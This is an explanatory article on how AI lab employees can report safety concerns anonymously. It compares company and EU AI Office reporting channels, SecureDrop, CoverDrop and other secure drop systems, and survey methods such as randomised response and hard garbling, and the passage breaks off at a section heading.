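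Koch told *Transformer* that an AI company he would not name had sent a cease-and-desist letter over AIWI's campaign to get companies to publish their policies. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, did not answer *Transformer*'s questions about publishing theirs. *The Information* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic publicly supported the California law that now requires large AI developers to offer an anonymous channel.

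### The European AI Office's tool

An insider can avoid the employer's channels by using the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which opened in November 2025. It sends reports to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. Anyone with a professional connection to one of these companies can use it, including contractors and shareholders. They can stay anonymous, attach documents, and answer questions through a secure inbox.

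According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), the AI Office has committed to confirming receipt of a report within seven working days and saying within fourteen whether the matter falls within its powers. It should then report on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) says that three staff members receive all the reports and need the reporter's consent before passing identifying details to third parties. AIWI thinks the design is strong but says it can't verify these protections in practice. It also advised on the drafting, so it is not neutral.

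People outside the EU can use the tool too. An engineer in San Francisco would get the same confidentiality, but not EU law's protection against retaliation, which was due to cover reports about the AI Act from August 2026.

Picking the right form matters because the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, a separate service open to the public, requires a name and contact details.

| Channel | Who receives the report | Can it be anonymous? | Can the recipient follow up? |
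|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Integrity Line | Compliance team | Yes | Yes, but with no deadline for safety concerns |
| Anthropic's channel for breaches of its scaling policy | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | Yes | Yes, but the Future of Life Institute found no deadlines |
| Google DeepMind's internal channels | Several options, including the legal department and an ethics officer | Yes, according to Google | Not clear from what Google has published |
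| Meta's planned procedure for AI risks | Governance staff, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Yes | Not stated |
| European AI Office's tool | Three designated officials | Yes | Yes, with feedback due in three to six months |

The European tool is the only one of these where someone other than the employer reads the report first. This advantage shrinks once the AI Office acts on the report. If the office asks a lab for the records of a particular test, the lab can guess that someone has talked and start listing who knew about the test. Officials could make this harder by asking for the records of twenty tests, but that would mean more work for both sides.

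The tool is also designed mainly for reporting breaches of the AI Act. According to its website, people can report other activities that could endanger health or public trust, but the AI Office may have no power to act on dangers that are legal. AIWI notes that the office's ability to enforce the Act is still unproven.

### Do anonymous reports lead anywhere?

Most of the evidence comes from other industries. NAVEX publishes yearly figures from its clients, who together receive more than a million reports a year. In recent years, investigators have confirmed close to half of the reports from people who gave their names and somewhat more than a third of the anonymous ones. That difference is too small for an employer to reasonably ignore anonymous reports.

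The gap has several possible explanations. Anonymous reporters may leave out details that would identify them, or never return to the mailbox to answer questions. Investigators may try less hard when nobody is waiting for an answer. People with weak evidence may be more likely to withhold their names. The clients' own investigators decide what counts as confirmed. Many reports concern everyday workplace conduct, such as bullying, which an employer can assess more easily than a disputed safety test.

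Tip lines also seem to help the companies that have them. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 2,110 cases of workplace fraud for its 2022 *Report to the Nations*. The median loss was $100,000 at organisations with a hotline and $200,000 at those without, and the fraud lasted a median of 12 months rather than 18. Organisations with hotlines probably have better controls in general, so the hotline may explain only part of the difference.

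In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch compared more than a million internal reports at American public companies, provided by NAVEX, with each company's later lawsuits and government fines. Companies with more reports than similar companies later had fewer lawsuits and fines, and the amounts were smaller. A one-standard-deviation increase in reports, roughly the gap between a typical company and one with clearly more reports than average, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

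So a board would be mistaken to treat a rise in reports as a sign of worsening conduct. It is harder to say whether the reports themselves prevented the lawsuits, because staff tend to speak up where they expect managers to listen, and managers who listen may avoid lawsuits for other reasons. The study also did not measure what happened to the people who reported.

More worryingly, AIWI says that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, involved people who had first reported internally. But most people report internally first anyway. AIWI says this happened in 75% of the Commission's successful cases in 2021, so internal reporters would make up most retaliation cases even if reporting internally were no riskier. Employers also can't punish someone for a confidential report to a regulator if they never hear about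 it. The figures don't separate anonymous reporters from named ones, so they can't show how much an anonymous line reduces the danger.

*Transformer*'s reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes that almost all of them tried an official channel without success before going to the press. Journalists rarely meet people whose problem the company fixed, so this can't show how often internal channels fail. It does mean that when many sources contact a newspaper, their employer already has a complaint on file that it can compare with any article that follows.

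AI labs also have fewer staff than the companies in these studies, and far fewer reports. NAVEX's typical client gets about 1.5 reports a year for every 100 employees. At that rate, a lab with 2,000 staff would get about 30, perhaps two or three of them about AI safety. AIWI wants labs to publish how many reports they receive and what came of them, which would help staff judge whether a line is worth using. But if a lab disclosed that it had received one anonymous safety report in the spring, and only one team had run a troubling test then, people would suspect someone on that team. Publishing a single total covering several years would be safer.

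In a separate analysis of NAVEX data, Welch and Stubben found that managers confirmed secondhand reports more often than firsthand ones. A colleague on another team who had heard about the missing test result could therefore file a credible report. The lab would probably still suspect the engineer first, but the engineer could truthfully deny writing it.

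## What does a secure drop system add?

A tip line's server receives the reporter's internet address, and the reporter has to trust the operator to discard it. A secure drop system is software that accepts messages and files over a network that hides the reporter's address from the recipient. It also encrypts the submissions for the recipient. The best known is SecureDrop, which newsrooms have used since 2013.

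### How Tor hides an address

When a laptop loads a web page, it gives the site an address to send the page to. An internet provider can usually match this address to a customer. Tor, a free network run largely by volunteers, passes the traffic through three computers, called relays, so the site never gets the laptop's address.

The user's software, Tor Browser, picks the three relays and wraps each request in three layers of encryption. The entry relay can remove only the outer layer, which contains the address of the middle relay. The middle relay removes the next layer and gets the address of the exit relay, which removes the last layer and gets the destination. The entry relay has the user's address and the exit relay has the destination, but no relay has both. A SecureDrop site also builds its own chain of relays to meet the visitor's, so neither end gets the other's address.

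Someone watching both ends of a Tor connection can still match them by timing. If a laptop sends 40 megabytes into Tor at 9.14 and a newsroom's server receives 40 megabytes moments later, the two are probably connected. The Tor Project estimates that the share of traffic an observer can unmask is roughly the square of the share of entrance and exit capacity they can see, so someone who sees a tenth of the capacity would unmask about 1% of the traffic. Tor's original design did not try to protect users from someone who could watch the whole network.

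### From a library to the newsroom

Suppose the engineer who knows about the missing test result decides to send it to a newspaper. BBC News' *A guide to using SecureDrop* tells sources to avoid their employer's devices, their employer's network and their home network. So the engineer takes a personal laptop to a library, installs Tor Browser and opens the newspaper's SecureDrop site.

The site generates a codename of seven random words, which works as both username and password. The words come from a list of about 7,000 (Myers, 2025, *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop*). That allows some 8 × 10²⁶ combinations, so the codename is about as hard to guess as a random password of 15 letters and digits. The engineer has to memorise it, because the site has no email address to send a reminder to. A written copy could be the only evidence of the visit left after Tor Browser closes and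 clears its record.

The engineer then types a message, attaches the test result and submits both. The newspaper's server encrypts them with the newspaper's public key. The server doesn't hold the private key, so a thief who copied its disk would get only scrambled files. According to SecureDrop's documentation, the software does not record the visitor's internet address or browser, and it keeps the date and time of only the latest message from each source.

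In the traditional set-up, a journalist downloads the encrypted files and carries them on a memory stick to a second laptop, which holds the private key and never connects to the internet. This protects the newspaper from malicious files, since malware on that laptop can't send anything out. It also protects the engineer, because some documents contain hidden code that contacts a server when someone opens them, which could alert the lab that its file had leaked.

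Instead of carrying files between machines, which is slow, newsrooms can now use one laptop that opens files in isolated compartments. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which maintains SecureDrop, says in *SecureDrop looking back at 2025* (2025) that this version has left its pilot stage.

The journalist can reply through the same system, but the engineer has to reopen the site and enter the seven words to see whether there is a reply. In workshops for *CoverDrop* (Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile and colleagues, 2022), British news organisations said that the manual handling delayed messages by about a day, and that some sources grew anxious and dropped out. According to interviews for *CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), reporters at the *Guardian* had no direct access to SecureDrop, so a small technical team passed messages back and forth.

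Journalists often ask sources to move to Signal, which is much quicker. But Signal leaves an app and a contact on the source's phone, and OpenAI reportedly found such traces when it checked its researchers' phones.

### GlobaLeaks

GlobaLeaks is free software that Italian developers first released in 2011. It is designed for organisations that process reports as cases, and its users include Italy's anti-corruption authority, Barcelona's city council and national branches of the campaign group Transparency International. The reporter fills in a questionnaire written by the organisation receiving the report and gets a 16-digit receipt for logging back in. Staff read the reports in a web browser, without a separate offline machine.

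Reporters can use GlobaLeaks through Tor or an ordinary browser. An ordinary browser is easier, but it reveals the reporter's IP address to the server, as visiting a tip line's website does. The software is designed not to record the address, but the reporter again has to trust the operator to run it honestly. One installation can serve many organisations, which saves money but gives a hacker or a court a single place to look for their reports.

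### The redesigned SecureDrop

A weakness of SecureDrop is that the server receives the engineer's message in readable form before encrypting it, so someone who had secretly taken control of the server could read messages as they arrived. This is one reason newsrooms have to keep the servers on their own premises. Another is that a court order for the data then has to go to the newsroom, which can contest it.

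End-to-end encryption would fix the weakness by scrambling the message on the engineer's laptop so that only the journalist could read it. The SecureDrop team built a prototype using Signal's encryption, but it was unsuitable because Signal stores a changing set of keys on the user's phone, while a SecureDrop source has to be able to return with only seven memorised words.

The team also considered storing each source's encrypted keys on the server. But Myers explains that a SecureDrop site may get only one or two visitors a day, so anyone inspecting the server could tell from a new file that the newspaper had a new source.

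The new design hides even the number of messages. Whenever someone checks for messages, the server sends a fixed number of encrypted clues, 500 in Myers's example. If the engineer has a message waiting, their software can open one of the clues and use its contents to fetch the message. Someone with no messages can't open any of the clues or tell how many lead to real messages. The server makes new clues for each request, so comparing Monday's clues with Tuesday's reveals nothing either.

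Berra, Linker and colleagues (2026), in *The SecureDrop Protocol*, formally analysed the security of the finished design, which also includes protection against future quantum computers. They found the design fast enough to run in a browser, and it should let newsrooms rent cloud servers instead of keeping their own. The foundation planned to start building it into SecureDrop in 2026, but the current documentation still requires two servers on the premises.

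One obstacle is that a browser runs whatever code a site sends it, so a hacked server could send code that leaks the message before encrypting it. The foundation is developing a separate tool, WEBCAT, to let browsers check the code before running it.

### When the tool itself is conspicuous

Tor hides which site a person visits, but anyone watching the connection can usually see that the person is using Tor. In December 2013 a Harvard student sent bomb threats through Tor to get out of an exam. The university checked who had used Tor on its wireless network in the hours before the threats, and the student confessed when the FBI questioned him.

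The same method would work against a whistleblower. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues imagine a leak that must have come from one of 67 civil servants. If the security service can see that only one of them used Tor, it can single out that person without knowing what they sent.

An AI lab can watch its own network and devices but not a library's, so the engineer's trip to the library defeats this method if the lab works alone. The trip may not defeat an intelligence service that can collect traffic from many networks. The Guardian also advises sources to avoid small networks where someone may be monitoring Tor use. A café next to the lab's office, full of lab staff and perhaps the lab's security team, would be a poor choice for similar reasons.

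### Hiding one message among millions

Cover traffic is a different defence. Many people's devices regularly send meaningless encrypted messages, and a source's device replaces one of its own with a real message. An observer who can't read the messages sees the same pattern from everyone.

*A Secure Submission System for Online Whistleblowing Platforms* (Roth, Güldenring and colleagues, 2013) proposed doing this with web adverts. In its system, AdLeaks, each advert contains code that makes the reader's browser encrypt a zero and send it to AdLeaks. A whistleblower installs a modified browser that sends encrypted pieces of a document instead.

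AdLeaks would receive far too many zeros to decrypt one by one, so its servers combine the messages first. They use a type of encryption in which multiplying encrypted numbers gives the encrypted sum of the original numbers. If five browsers send 0, 0, 37, 0 and 0, the combined message decrypts to 37, and AdLeaks recovers that piece of the document. If two whistleblowers send 37 and 12 in the same batch, the result is 49, and AdLeaks can't recover either number. The whistleblower's software sends extra pieces so that AdLeaks can rebuild the document even when some are lost.

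This is very slow. Roth and colleagues calculated that a 2-megabyte file sent at 50 messages a day would take about 21 days to arrive. AdLeaks also can't send replies. The whistleblower has to get the modified browser without anyone noticing, since downloading it would be as revealing as using Tor. The researchers suggested putting it on the free discs that came with magazines.

CoverDrop avoids this problem by using an app that people already have. The *Guardian* first deployed CoverDrop in its news app in April 2025, under the name Secure Messaging. Every copy of the app sends CoverDrop messages, even if its owner has never opened the feature.

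A source picks a journalist or a news desk in the app and types a message. The app compresses the text and pads it to exactly 512 bytes, which is typically enough for more than 800 characters. It then encrypts the text twice, first for the journalist and then for a computer at the *Guardian* called the CoverNode. The encrypted message is about 800 bytes long, the same length as a decoy.

The original design sent one message an hour, but phones restrict what apps can do in the background. The deployed version waits until the reader leaves the app, then sends two messages after a random delay that averages about ten minutes. If the reader hasn't written anything, both are decoys. The delay makes it harder to tell from the timing whether someone was reading the news or writing to a journalist.

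The CoverNode removes the outer encryption, discards the decoys and shuffles the real messages. It publishes them in fixed-size batches, adding new decoys to fill each one, and each journalist's software tries to open every message in the batch. Hugenroth and colleagues give an example with invented figures for an app with up to five million daily users. The CoverNode would receive up to 850,000 messages an hour, of which 50 to 100 would be real. It would publish 500 at a time, either after receiving 500,000 messages or after an hour if it had received at least 100,000. A message would wait at the CoverNode for 17 to 30 minutes on average.

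Replies come back the same way, but the app downloads them at most once a day. CoverDrop also can't carry files. A journalist who wants the test result itself has to direct the engineer to SecureDrop or the mail, and using SecureDrop would again make the engineer's use of Tor visible.

### Whom CoverDrop protects against

Hugenroth and colleagues assume an adversary who can watch all of a suspect's internet traffic, read everything on the *Guardian*'s rented cloud servers, and seize the suspect's phone. Every copy of the app stores an encrypted file of the same size, so the file's presence doesn't show that the owner has written to anyone. On phones with a suitable security chip, a three-word passphrase protects the file. The chip limits guessing to about one attempt a second, so trying every combination would take around 14,000 years.

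These protections have limits. Spyware that records the screen can capture messages as the source types them. Someone who secretly copies the phone's storage twice may be able to see that the file has changed. 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* on an earlier version also lists, as a medium-severity finding, a way to reach messages without a passphrase prompt.

The source has to trust the *Guardian* more than a SecureDrop source would, because the CoverNode can distinguish real messages from decoys and the messages don't travel through Tor. Anyone who had the CoverNode's keys and a record of the traffic could work out which addresses had sent real messages, but couldn't read the messages. The *Guardian* therefore keeps the CoverNode in a secure room in its own offices.

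Having millions of readers also doesn't increase the number of people who knew about a particular test. If three of the twelve people who read the test report use the *Guardian*'s app, and the *Guardian* publishes the story, the lab may look at those three first. They can truthfully say that many people have the app, so they are in a better position than someone who was the only one of the twelve to use Tor.

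| System | What someone watching the source's connection sees | Can the recipient link a message to an address? | Files | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDrop | Tor, but not which site | No | Yes | About a day's delay |
| GlobaLeaks | The reporting site, or only Tor | Possibly, unless the source uses Tor | Yes | Depends on staff |
| AdLeaks (prototype) | Ordinary adverts | Not if its servers are honest | Yes | About three weeks for 2 megabytes, with no replies |
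| CoverDrop | An ordinary news app | Yes, if it misuses its keys | No | Often under an hour to the journalist, up to a day to collect a reply |

The evidence for these systems comes mostly from audits and mathematical analysis. Their successes are hard to count because a source who stays anonymous rarely becomes a public case.

### What stays exposed

None of these systems hides who opened the document. SecureDrop would have spared Reality Winner the Augusta postmark, but not the print log.

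Secure drop systems also don't remove clues from the text, and a careless recipient can pass these on to the lab. A newspaper that sends the lab the original file for comment may be returning a marked copy. SecureDrop gives journalists a safe place to strip hidden data from a file, but it can't make them use it or stop them from quoting a sentence that could identify the source.

*Guardian* staff told Hugenroth and colleagues that sources also seldom stay anonymous to the journalist once an investigation is under way, because the journalist may need to confirm that the source works at the company. From then on, the source relies on the journalist to keep their identity confidential.

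### Could a regulator or nonprofit run one?

SecureDrop's software is free, and the project estimates that the hardware costs $2,000 to $3,000. Installation takes an administrator who knows Linux at least a day, and the documentation recommends allowing a week to finish and test it. Training a group of staff takes at least another day. One to three people should check the inbox regularly, and a second administrator has to be able to take over when the first is on holiday.

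Staff time would cost far more than the equipment. According to GIJN, Psst.org, the nonprofit that Jennifer Gibson co-founded, received roughly 100 requests for help in its first year, or about two a week. A channel only for AI labs might get fewer, but someone would still have to check it every working day, because a report about an unsafe release could be useless a week later. At least one person reading the reports would also have to understand model testing well enough to ask useful questions. A sensible minimum would be two trained readers and two administrators, though in a small nonprofit the same people might do both jobs.

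Security would be harder for a small organisation. Its inbox could contain details of unpublished weaknesses in several labs' systems, which would attract foreign intelligence services. SecureDrop needs a locked room for its servers, and many nonprofits work remotely. Nonprofits couldn't solve this by sharing a server, because SecureDrop forbids it. A court could order whoever ran the shared server to hand over data without the others knowing. The redesigned protocol may eventually make a rented server safe enough.

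A regulator would also need more than a way to receive reports. Wechta, Kutyłowski and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Anonymous Inbox* (2026) that the EU's whistleblowing directive requires channels to meet deadlines, keep auditable records and limit reporting to people entitled to use the channel. But SecureDrop encourages journalists to delete material from the server regularly. A regulator could use SecureDrop to receive reports and keep a separate case file with identifying details removed. GlobaLeaks is closer to a case-management system, but a regulator that chose it should tell AI staff to connect through Tor.

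CoverDrop would not suit a regulator or a nonprofit, because it needs an app that many people open every day for other reasons. An app made for AI whistleblowers would expose anyone who had it on their phone. Even visiting the website of a nonprofit that advises only AI insiders is more revealing than visiting a newspaper's. A regulator could reduce this risk by printing its SecureDrop address in the general guidance that lab staff already read for work, so they wouldn't have to search for it.

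## Can randomised answers hide who raised a concern?

A secure drop system can hide an insider's connection to a newspaper, but if only twelve people read the leaked test report, the lab still has a list of twelve suspects. Another approach is to ask everyone at the lab the same question and randomly change some of the answers. An employee whose recorded answer is "yes" can then truthfully say that it may be the result of chance. However, the recipient gets only an estimate of how many people are worried, with no account of what worries them.

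### Warner's spinner

Surveys on sensitive subjects are inaccurate because some people refuse to answer and others lie. In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner proposed a way for people to answer while keeping their secret from the interviewer. The interviewer hands over a spinner that points to "group A" with a known probability, p, and to "group B" the rest of the time. The respondent spins it out of sight and says only whether it pointed to their own group. The interviewer hears "yes" or "no" without knowing which group the answer refers to.

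Warner also described a mathematically equivalent version that is easier to follow. Each person gives their true answer with probability p and the opposite answer otherwise. Suppose a lab asks its 200 staff whether they think the company is hiding a serious safety problem, and sets p at 0.75. An employee who thinks so has a 75% chance of answering "yes", and one who doesn't has a 25% chance.

Suppose the lab thinks there is a 10% chance that an employee is worried, and then obtains that person's recorded "yes". Out of 1,000 such employees, 100 would be worried and would give 75 "yes" answers, while the other 900 would give 225. Only 75 of the 300 "yes" answers come from worried people, so the lab's estimate should rise from 10% to 25%. A recorded "no" should lower it to 25 in 700, or about 4%.

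The lab can still estimate how many people are worried. If s is the true share, the expected share of "yes" answers, y, is:

y = 0.75s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.25 + 0.5s

Rearranging gives s = (y − 0.25) / 0.5. If 65 of the 200 staff answer "yes", y is 0.325 and the estimate of s is 0.15, or 30 people. For any other p, the formula is s = (y − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1). When p is 0.5, the answers are coin flips and the formula divides by zero.

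### What epsilon measures

Differential privacy measures this protection with a number, epsilon. A survey is differentially private if changing one person's true answer can make any result at most e^epsilon times as likely, where e is about 2.718. In the lab's survey, a "yes" is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 times as likely from a worried employee as from an unworried one, so epsilon is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If epsilon were zero, the answers would reveal nothing about anyone.

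An epsilon of 1.1 means that one answer can at most triple the odds that a person is worried, whatever else the lab knows. For the employee above, the odds rose from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. Tripling matters more for someone the lab already suspects. A recorded "yes" would raise the probability for the objector among the twelve readers from 48% to 73%.

### Thirty worried staff, or one

Chance also makes the estimate noisy. Each answer has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25, so the number of "yes" answers from 200 people has a standard deviation of about 6. Dividing by 0.5 in the formula doubles this, so the estimate is typically off by about 12 people, or 6 percentage points.

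If 30 people are worried, the lab's board will usually get an estimate between 18 and 42, and occasionally one as low as 6 or as high as 54. The board can be fairly confident that someone is worried, since a survey of 200 staff with no worries would produce an estimate of 30 or more only about once in a hundred surveys. But it can't tell whether the problem worries a handful of people or a quarter of the company.

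The number of "yes" answers would not reveal a lone worried employee. They would raise the expected number from 50 to 50.5, while chance alone moves the actual number by about 6.

Warner calculated that, when half the population belongs to the sensitive group, a randomised survey with p at 0.75 needs about 400 people to be as precise as a direct survey of 100 who all tell the truth. But frightened people often don't tell the truth. If 30 staff are worried and only 10 admit it when asked directly, the survey undercounts by 20, and repeating it won't help. The randomised survey's typical error of 12 is smaller, provided people trust it enough to follow the instructions.

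Much less noise is needed if staff trust someone to count their true answers. That person adds one random number to the total before publishing it. One person can change the total by at most 1, so a fairly small random number is enough to hide them. The number is usually drawn from a Laplace distribution, in which values become exponentially less likely the further they are from zero. Its standard deviation is √2 divided by epsilon, which is 1.3 people at the same epsilon of 1.1. If 30 people are worried, the published figure will fall between 27 and 33 about 96% of the time.

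The trusted counter does so much better because it adds noise once, while randomised response adds it 200 times. But the counter also holds everyone's true answers, which a court could demand or a hacker could steal. Staff can avoid this by using a cryptographic protocol that counts the answers without a trusted party.

Even the trusted counter can't reliably tell the board whether one employee is worried or none is. If the board considers the two equally likely beforehand, its best guess from the published figure would be right about 71% of the time. No method can fix this without weakening the protection, because if the board could be sure that exactly one person was worried, a manager who knew how the other 199 had answered could identify that person.

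### What repeated surveys give away

A lab that wants to spot a growing problem might run the survey every quarter. Each round reveals a little more about each person, and in the worst case the epsilons add up. Two recorded "yes" answers from the same employee multiply the odds that the employee is worried by 9, which raises the lab's suspicion from 10% to 50%. Three raise it to 75%, and four to 90%. About a third of worried employees would have four "yes" answers recorded in a row, compared with one in 256 of the others.

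The lab could instead split one year's epsilon across the four surveys. Each person would then give their true answer only 57% of the time, and the typical error in each survey would rise from 12 people to about 51, which would make the survey almost useless. A trusted counter's error would rise from 1.3 people to about 5, which is still small enough to notice 30 worried staff.

Another solution is to store each person's first randomised answer and reuse it for as long as their true answer stays the same. This stops anyone from averaging out the noise, but a changed answer may show that something happened to that person in the spring.

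### Recording some "no" answers as "yes"

Randomised response relies on people following instructions that may frighten them. If an unworried employee's spin lands on an instruction to say "yes", the answer that sounds like a complaint, the safest choice is to say "no" anyway. Once enough people do this, nearly every remaining "yes" comes from someone who is worried, and nobody can plausibly attribute their "yes" to the spinner. Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, argue on theoretical grounds that where people fear retaliation, randomised response is no better than asking directly.

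Their alternative is hard garbling, in which the survey software records every "yes" as "yes" and changes a fixed share of "no" answers to "yes". Nobody has to make a false complaint, and some complaints appear in the records even if every employee says "no". In Chassang and Zehnder's laboratory experiments, people passed on more information this way than when asked directly. In an earlier version of the work (Chassang and Zehnder, 2019), players at first did not behave as the theory predicted, but came closer once they could learn from other players' results.

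Suppose the software changes 20% of "no" answers to "yes". If the lab thought there was a 10% chance that an employee had answered "yes", a recorded "yes" should raise that to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 36%. That is higher than the 25% under randomised response, but the employee is still more likely to have answered "no".

Under hard garbling, a recorded "no" proves that the person said "no". Someone who said "no" has an 80% chance of a recorded "no", and someone who said "yes" has no chance of one. Hard garbling is therefore not differentially private, because no finite epsilon can bound the ratio between those chances.

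This matters most in a small group. If one of the twelve readers of the test report says "yes" and the software changes two of the other eleven answers to "yes", the records contain three complaints. A lab that obtained them could clear nine people and would have a one-in-three chance of picking the real complainant from the other three. It might also punish two people who never complained.

Garbling produces a more accurate count than randomised response. With 30 worried staff out of 200, the typical error is about 6.5 people if the software decides independently for each person whether to record a "yes" whatever they say. The error falls to about 2.5 if the software instead marks exactly 40 people in advance. safely-report, an application for running such surveys, offers both methods. But marking a fixed number can expose people in small teams. If a manager knows that the software marked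 two people in a team of ten and sees three complaints, at least one must be real.

| Method | Who handles the true answers | Suspicion after a recorded "yes", starting at 10% | Typical error when 30 of 200 are worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response, p = 0.75 | Only the respondent | 25% | 12 people |
| Garbling, each "no" changed with a 20% chance | The interviewer or software | 36% | 6.5 people |
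| Garbling, exactly 40 people marked in advance | The interviewer or software | About 36% | 2.5 people |
| Trusted counter with Laplace noise | The counter | Does not apply, as only the total is published | 1.3 people |

### Making threats expensive

Even a manager who never sees the survey records can work out that someone complained if an investigation follows. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models this problem with a manager who may misbehave, one employee who knows, and a principal, such as a board or regulator, who can investigate. Anonymity is worthless here because the manager knows that only that employee could have reported. The paper gives the example of two police officers on patrol together. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suspect that such small groups explain why earlier studies found that anonymous channels made people little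 more willing to report.

Suppose the regulator investigates 60% of reports and never investigates without one. The manager can threaten to ruin the employee's career if an investigator ever arrives. If the threat works, the employee stays silent and no investigator comes, so the manager never has to carry it out and loses nothing by making it.

Now suppose the regulator also investigates 20% of the time when nobody has reported. The employee gains less by staying silent, because silence now cuts the chance of punishment from 60% to 20% instead of to zero. The manager therefore has to threaten something worse to deter a report as strongly. To keep the threat believable, the manager also has to punish a silent employee one time in five. If punishment also hurts the manager, for example through the loss of a good engineer, the threat may no longer be worth making.

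This means the regulator will sometimes investigate people nobody has accused. It can do so less often by lowering both the investigation rate after a complaint and the rate without one. In the model, the employee's decision to report depends on the ratio between these rates, as long as the manager's behaviour stays the same. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore suggest starting with low rates, such as 6% and 2%, and adjusting the ratio until people are willing to complain. The regulator can then raise both rates together, to 60% and 20% in this example.

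The published version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), adds a warning that a well-meaning principal who responds too readily to reports will stop receiving them. An AI regulator that visited a lab only after a tip would make this mistake.

Garbled surveys create the same uncertainty by recording some complaints that nobody made. A board that acts on recorded complaints will sometimes act against a manager nobody complained about, so a manager can't treat its action as proof that someone complained. For the same reason, the board can't fairly dismiss anyone because of a recorded complaint. It would have to start with something milder, such as training or a routine review.

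The argument is weaker when managers lose little by punishing someone. Leaving an engineer off the next project may do a lab manager very little harm, especially if several others could do the work. The argument also doesn't help an employee whose manager punishes people out of anger, without considering the consequences.

### The garment-factory experiment

The best field evidence for garbling comes from *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers worked with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh whose senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated workers. Interviewers from a local university phoned 2,245 workers from two of the manufacturer's factories outside working hours. The trial ran from September to November 2021, according to its public record in the AEA RCT Registry, *Survey Design for Sensitive Information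 in Organizations*. About four in five of the workers were women, and more than nine in ten managers were men.

The interviewers asked workers whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned some workers to direct questions and others to hard garbling with a 20% rate. The interviewer told the garbling group that the system would always record a "yes" correctly but would sometimes record a "no" as "yes", so that at least one in five recorded answers would be "yes". The researchers also tested whether chatting with workers first, or not asking about their team and supervisor, helped.

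Among workers who got direct questions, no extra chat and the usual questions about their team, 9.9% reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. The effects of garbling reported below exclude the "yes" answers that the software added.

| Type of behaviour | Reported when asked directly | Increase from garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points | 45% |
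| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points | 271% |

The relative increases look large partly because so few people complained when asked directly. The percentage-point increases are similar for all three questions, but uncertain. In slides from December 2024, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024) report almost the same effects with larger standard errors. Based on their figures, the increase for sexual harassment is somewhere between about 1 and 9 percentage points.

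Neither chatting first nor leaving out the team questions had a clear effect on its own. Chatting may have encouraged women to report and discouraged men, perhaps because all the interviewers were women. Combining garbling, chatting and fewer identifying questions seemed to work better than their separate effects would suggest, but the evidence was strong only for reports of threats.

The increases don't seem to come from garbling confusing workers into saying "yes", even though the average worker had fewer than seven years of schooling. About 9% of workers got at least one of two true-or-false questions about the method wrong. When Boudreau and colleagues counted all of those workers as having said "no", the increases were still between 3.6 and 3.8 points. Greater trust in the interviewer because of the reassuring script doesn't seem to explain the increases either. If it did, the garbling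 group should also have complained more on a later question about supervisors obstructing leave, which the interviewers asked everyone directly, but it didn't.

Most victims were the only victim in their team. The researchers estimated that 40% of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment under garbling, but only 8% of those teams had a second. They interviewed about seven people per team this way, so they will have missed some victims. Even so, a company that waited for two complaints before acting would probably overlook most of the teams with a problem.

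The experiment doesn't show how garbling would work over several years. Managers might make harsher threats once they understood it, and some workers might use its protection to make false complaints. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a follow-up across several factories that supply an international clothing company. The follow-up is meant to compare higher and lower garbling rates.

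AI lab staff would probably understand the method easily, but they would also ask who wrote the software and who could read its logs. The garment workers had to trust an interviewer who heard their real answers. Lab staff would have good reason to refuse a garbled survey run on the lab's own servers, but might accept one from an outside body they already trusted. Workers also experience harassment personally, whereas deciding whether a company is hiding a safety problem takes judgement, and colleagues with the same facts could reach different answers.

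### When an audit gives the reporter away

A lab may infer from an inspection, as from a European AI Office request for records, that someone reported a concern. In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (July 2026), Richter and Kusner apply differential privacy to an auditor's choice of whom to inspect. They study how the auditor can base that choice on reports without revealing whether any particular report exists.

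In their model, an auditor monitors a fixed number of targets, which could be companies, or teams and product lines within a company. In each period the auditor receives any new reports and picks one target to audit. After an audit, the target's count of reports goes back to zero. The adversary is the audited organisation. It sees every choice the auditor makes, knows exactly how the auditor makes them, and may know about every report except the one in question.

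Richter and Kusner use a form of differential privacy with a second number, delta. In this form, the probability of any outcome with the report can be at most e^epsilon times its probability without the report, plus delta. They set epsilon to zero, so one report can change the probability of any set of audit decisions over the whole period by at most delta.

If delta is 0.10 and the lab initially thinks there is a 50% chance that someone filed the report, it could guess correctly at most 55% of the time after watching the audits. Whatever the lab initially believes, the audits raise its chance of guessing correctly by at most half of delta. If it initially thinks the chance of a report is 10%, it would be right 90% of the time by always guessing "no report", and the audits could raise that to at most 91%.

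This guarantee limits how often the lab guesses correctly on average, which is weaker than limiting how sure it can be in every case. An auditor who openly confirmed one report in ten and revealed nothing about the others would meet the definition with delta at 0.10. An epsilon of 1.1 with delta at zero would rule that out, because no single result could more than triple the odds.

#### Why the simple method fails

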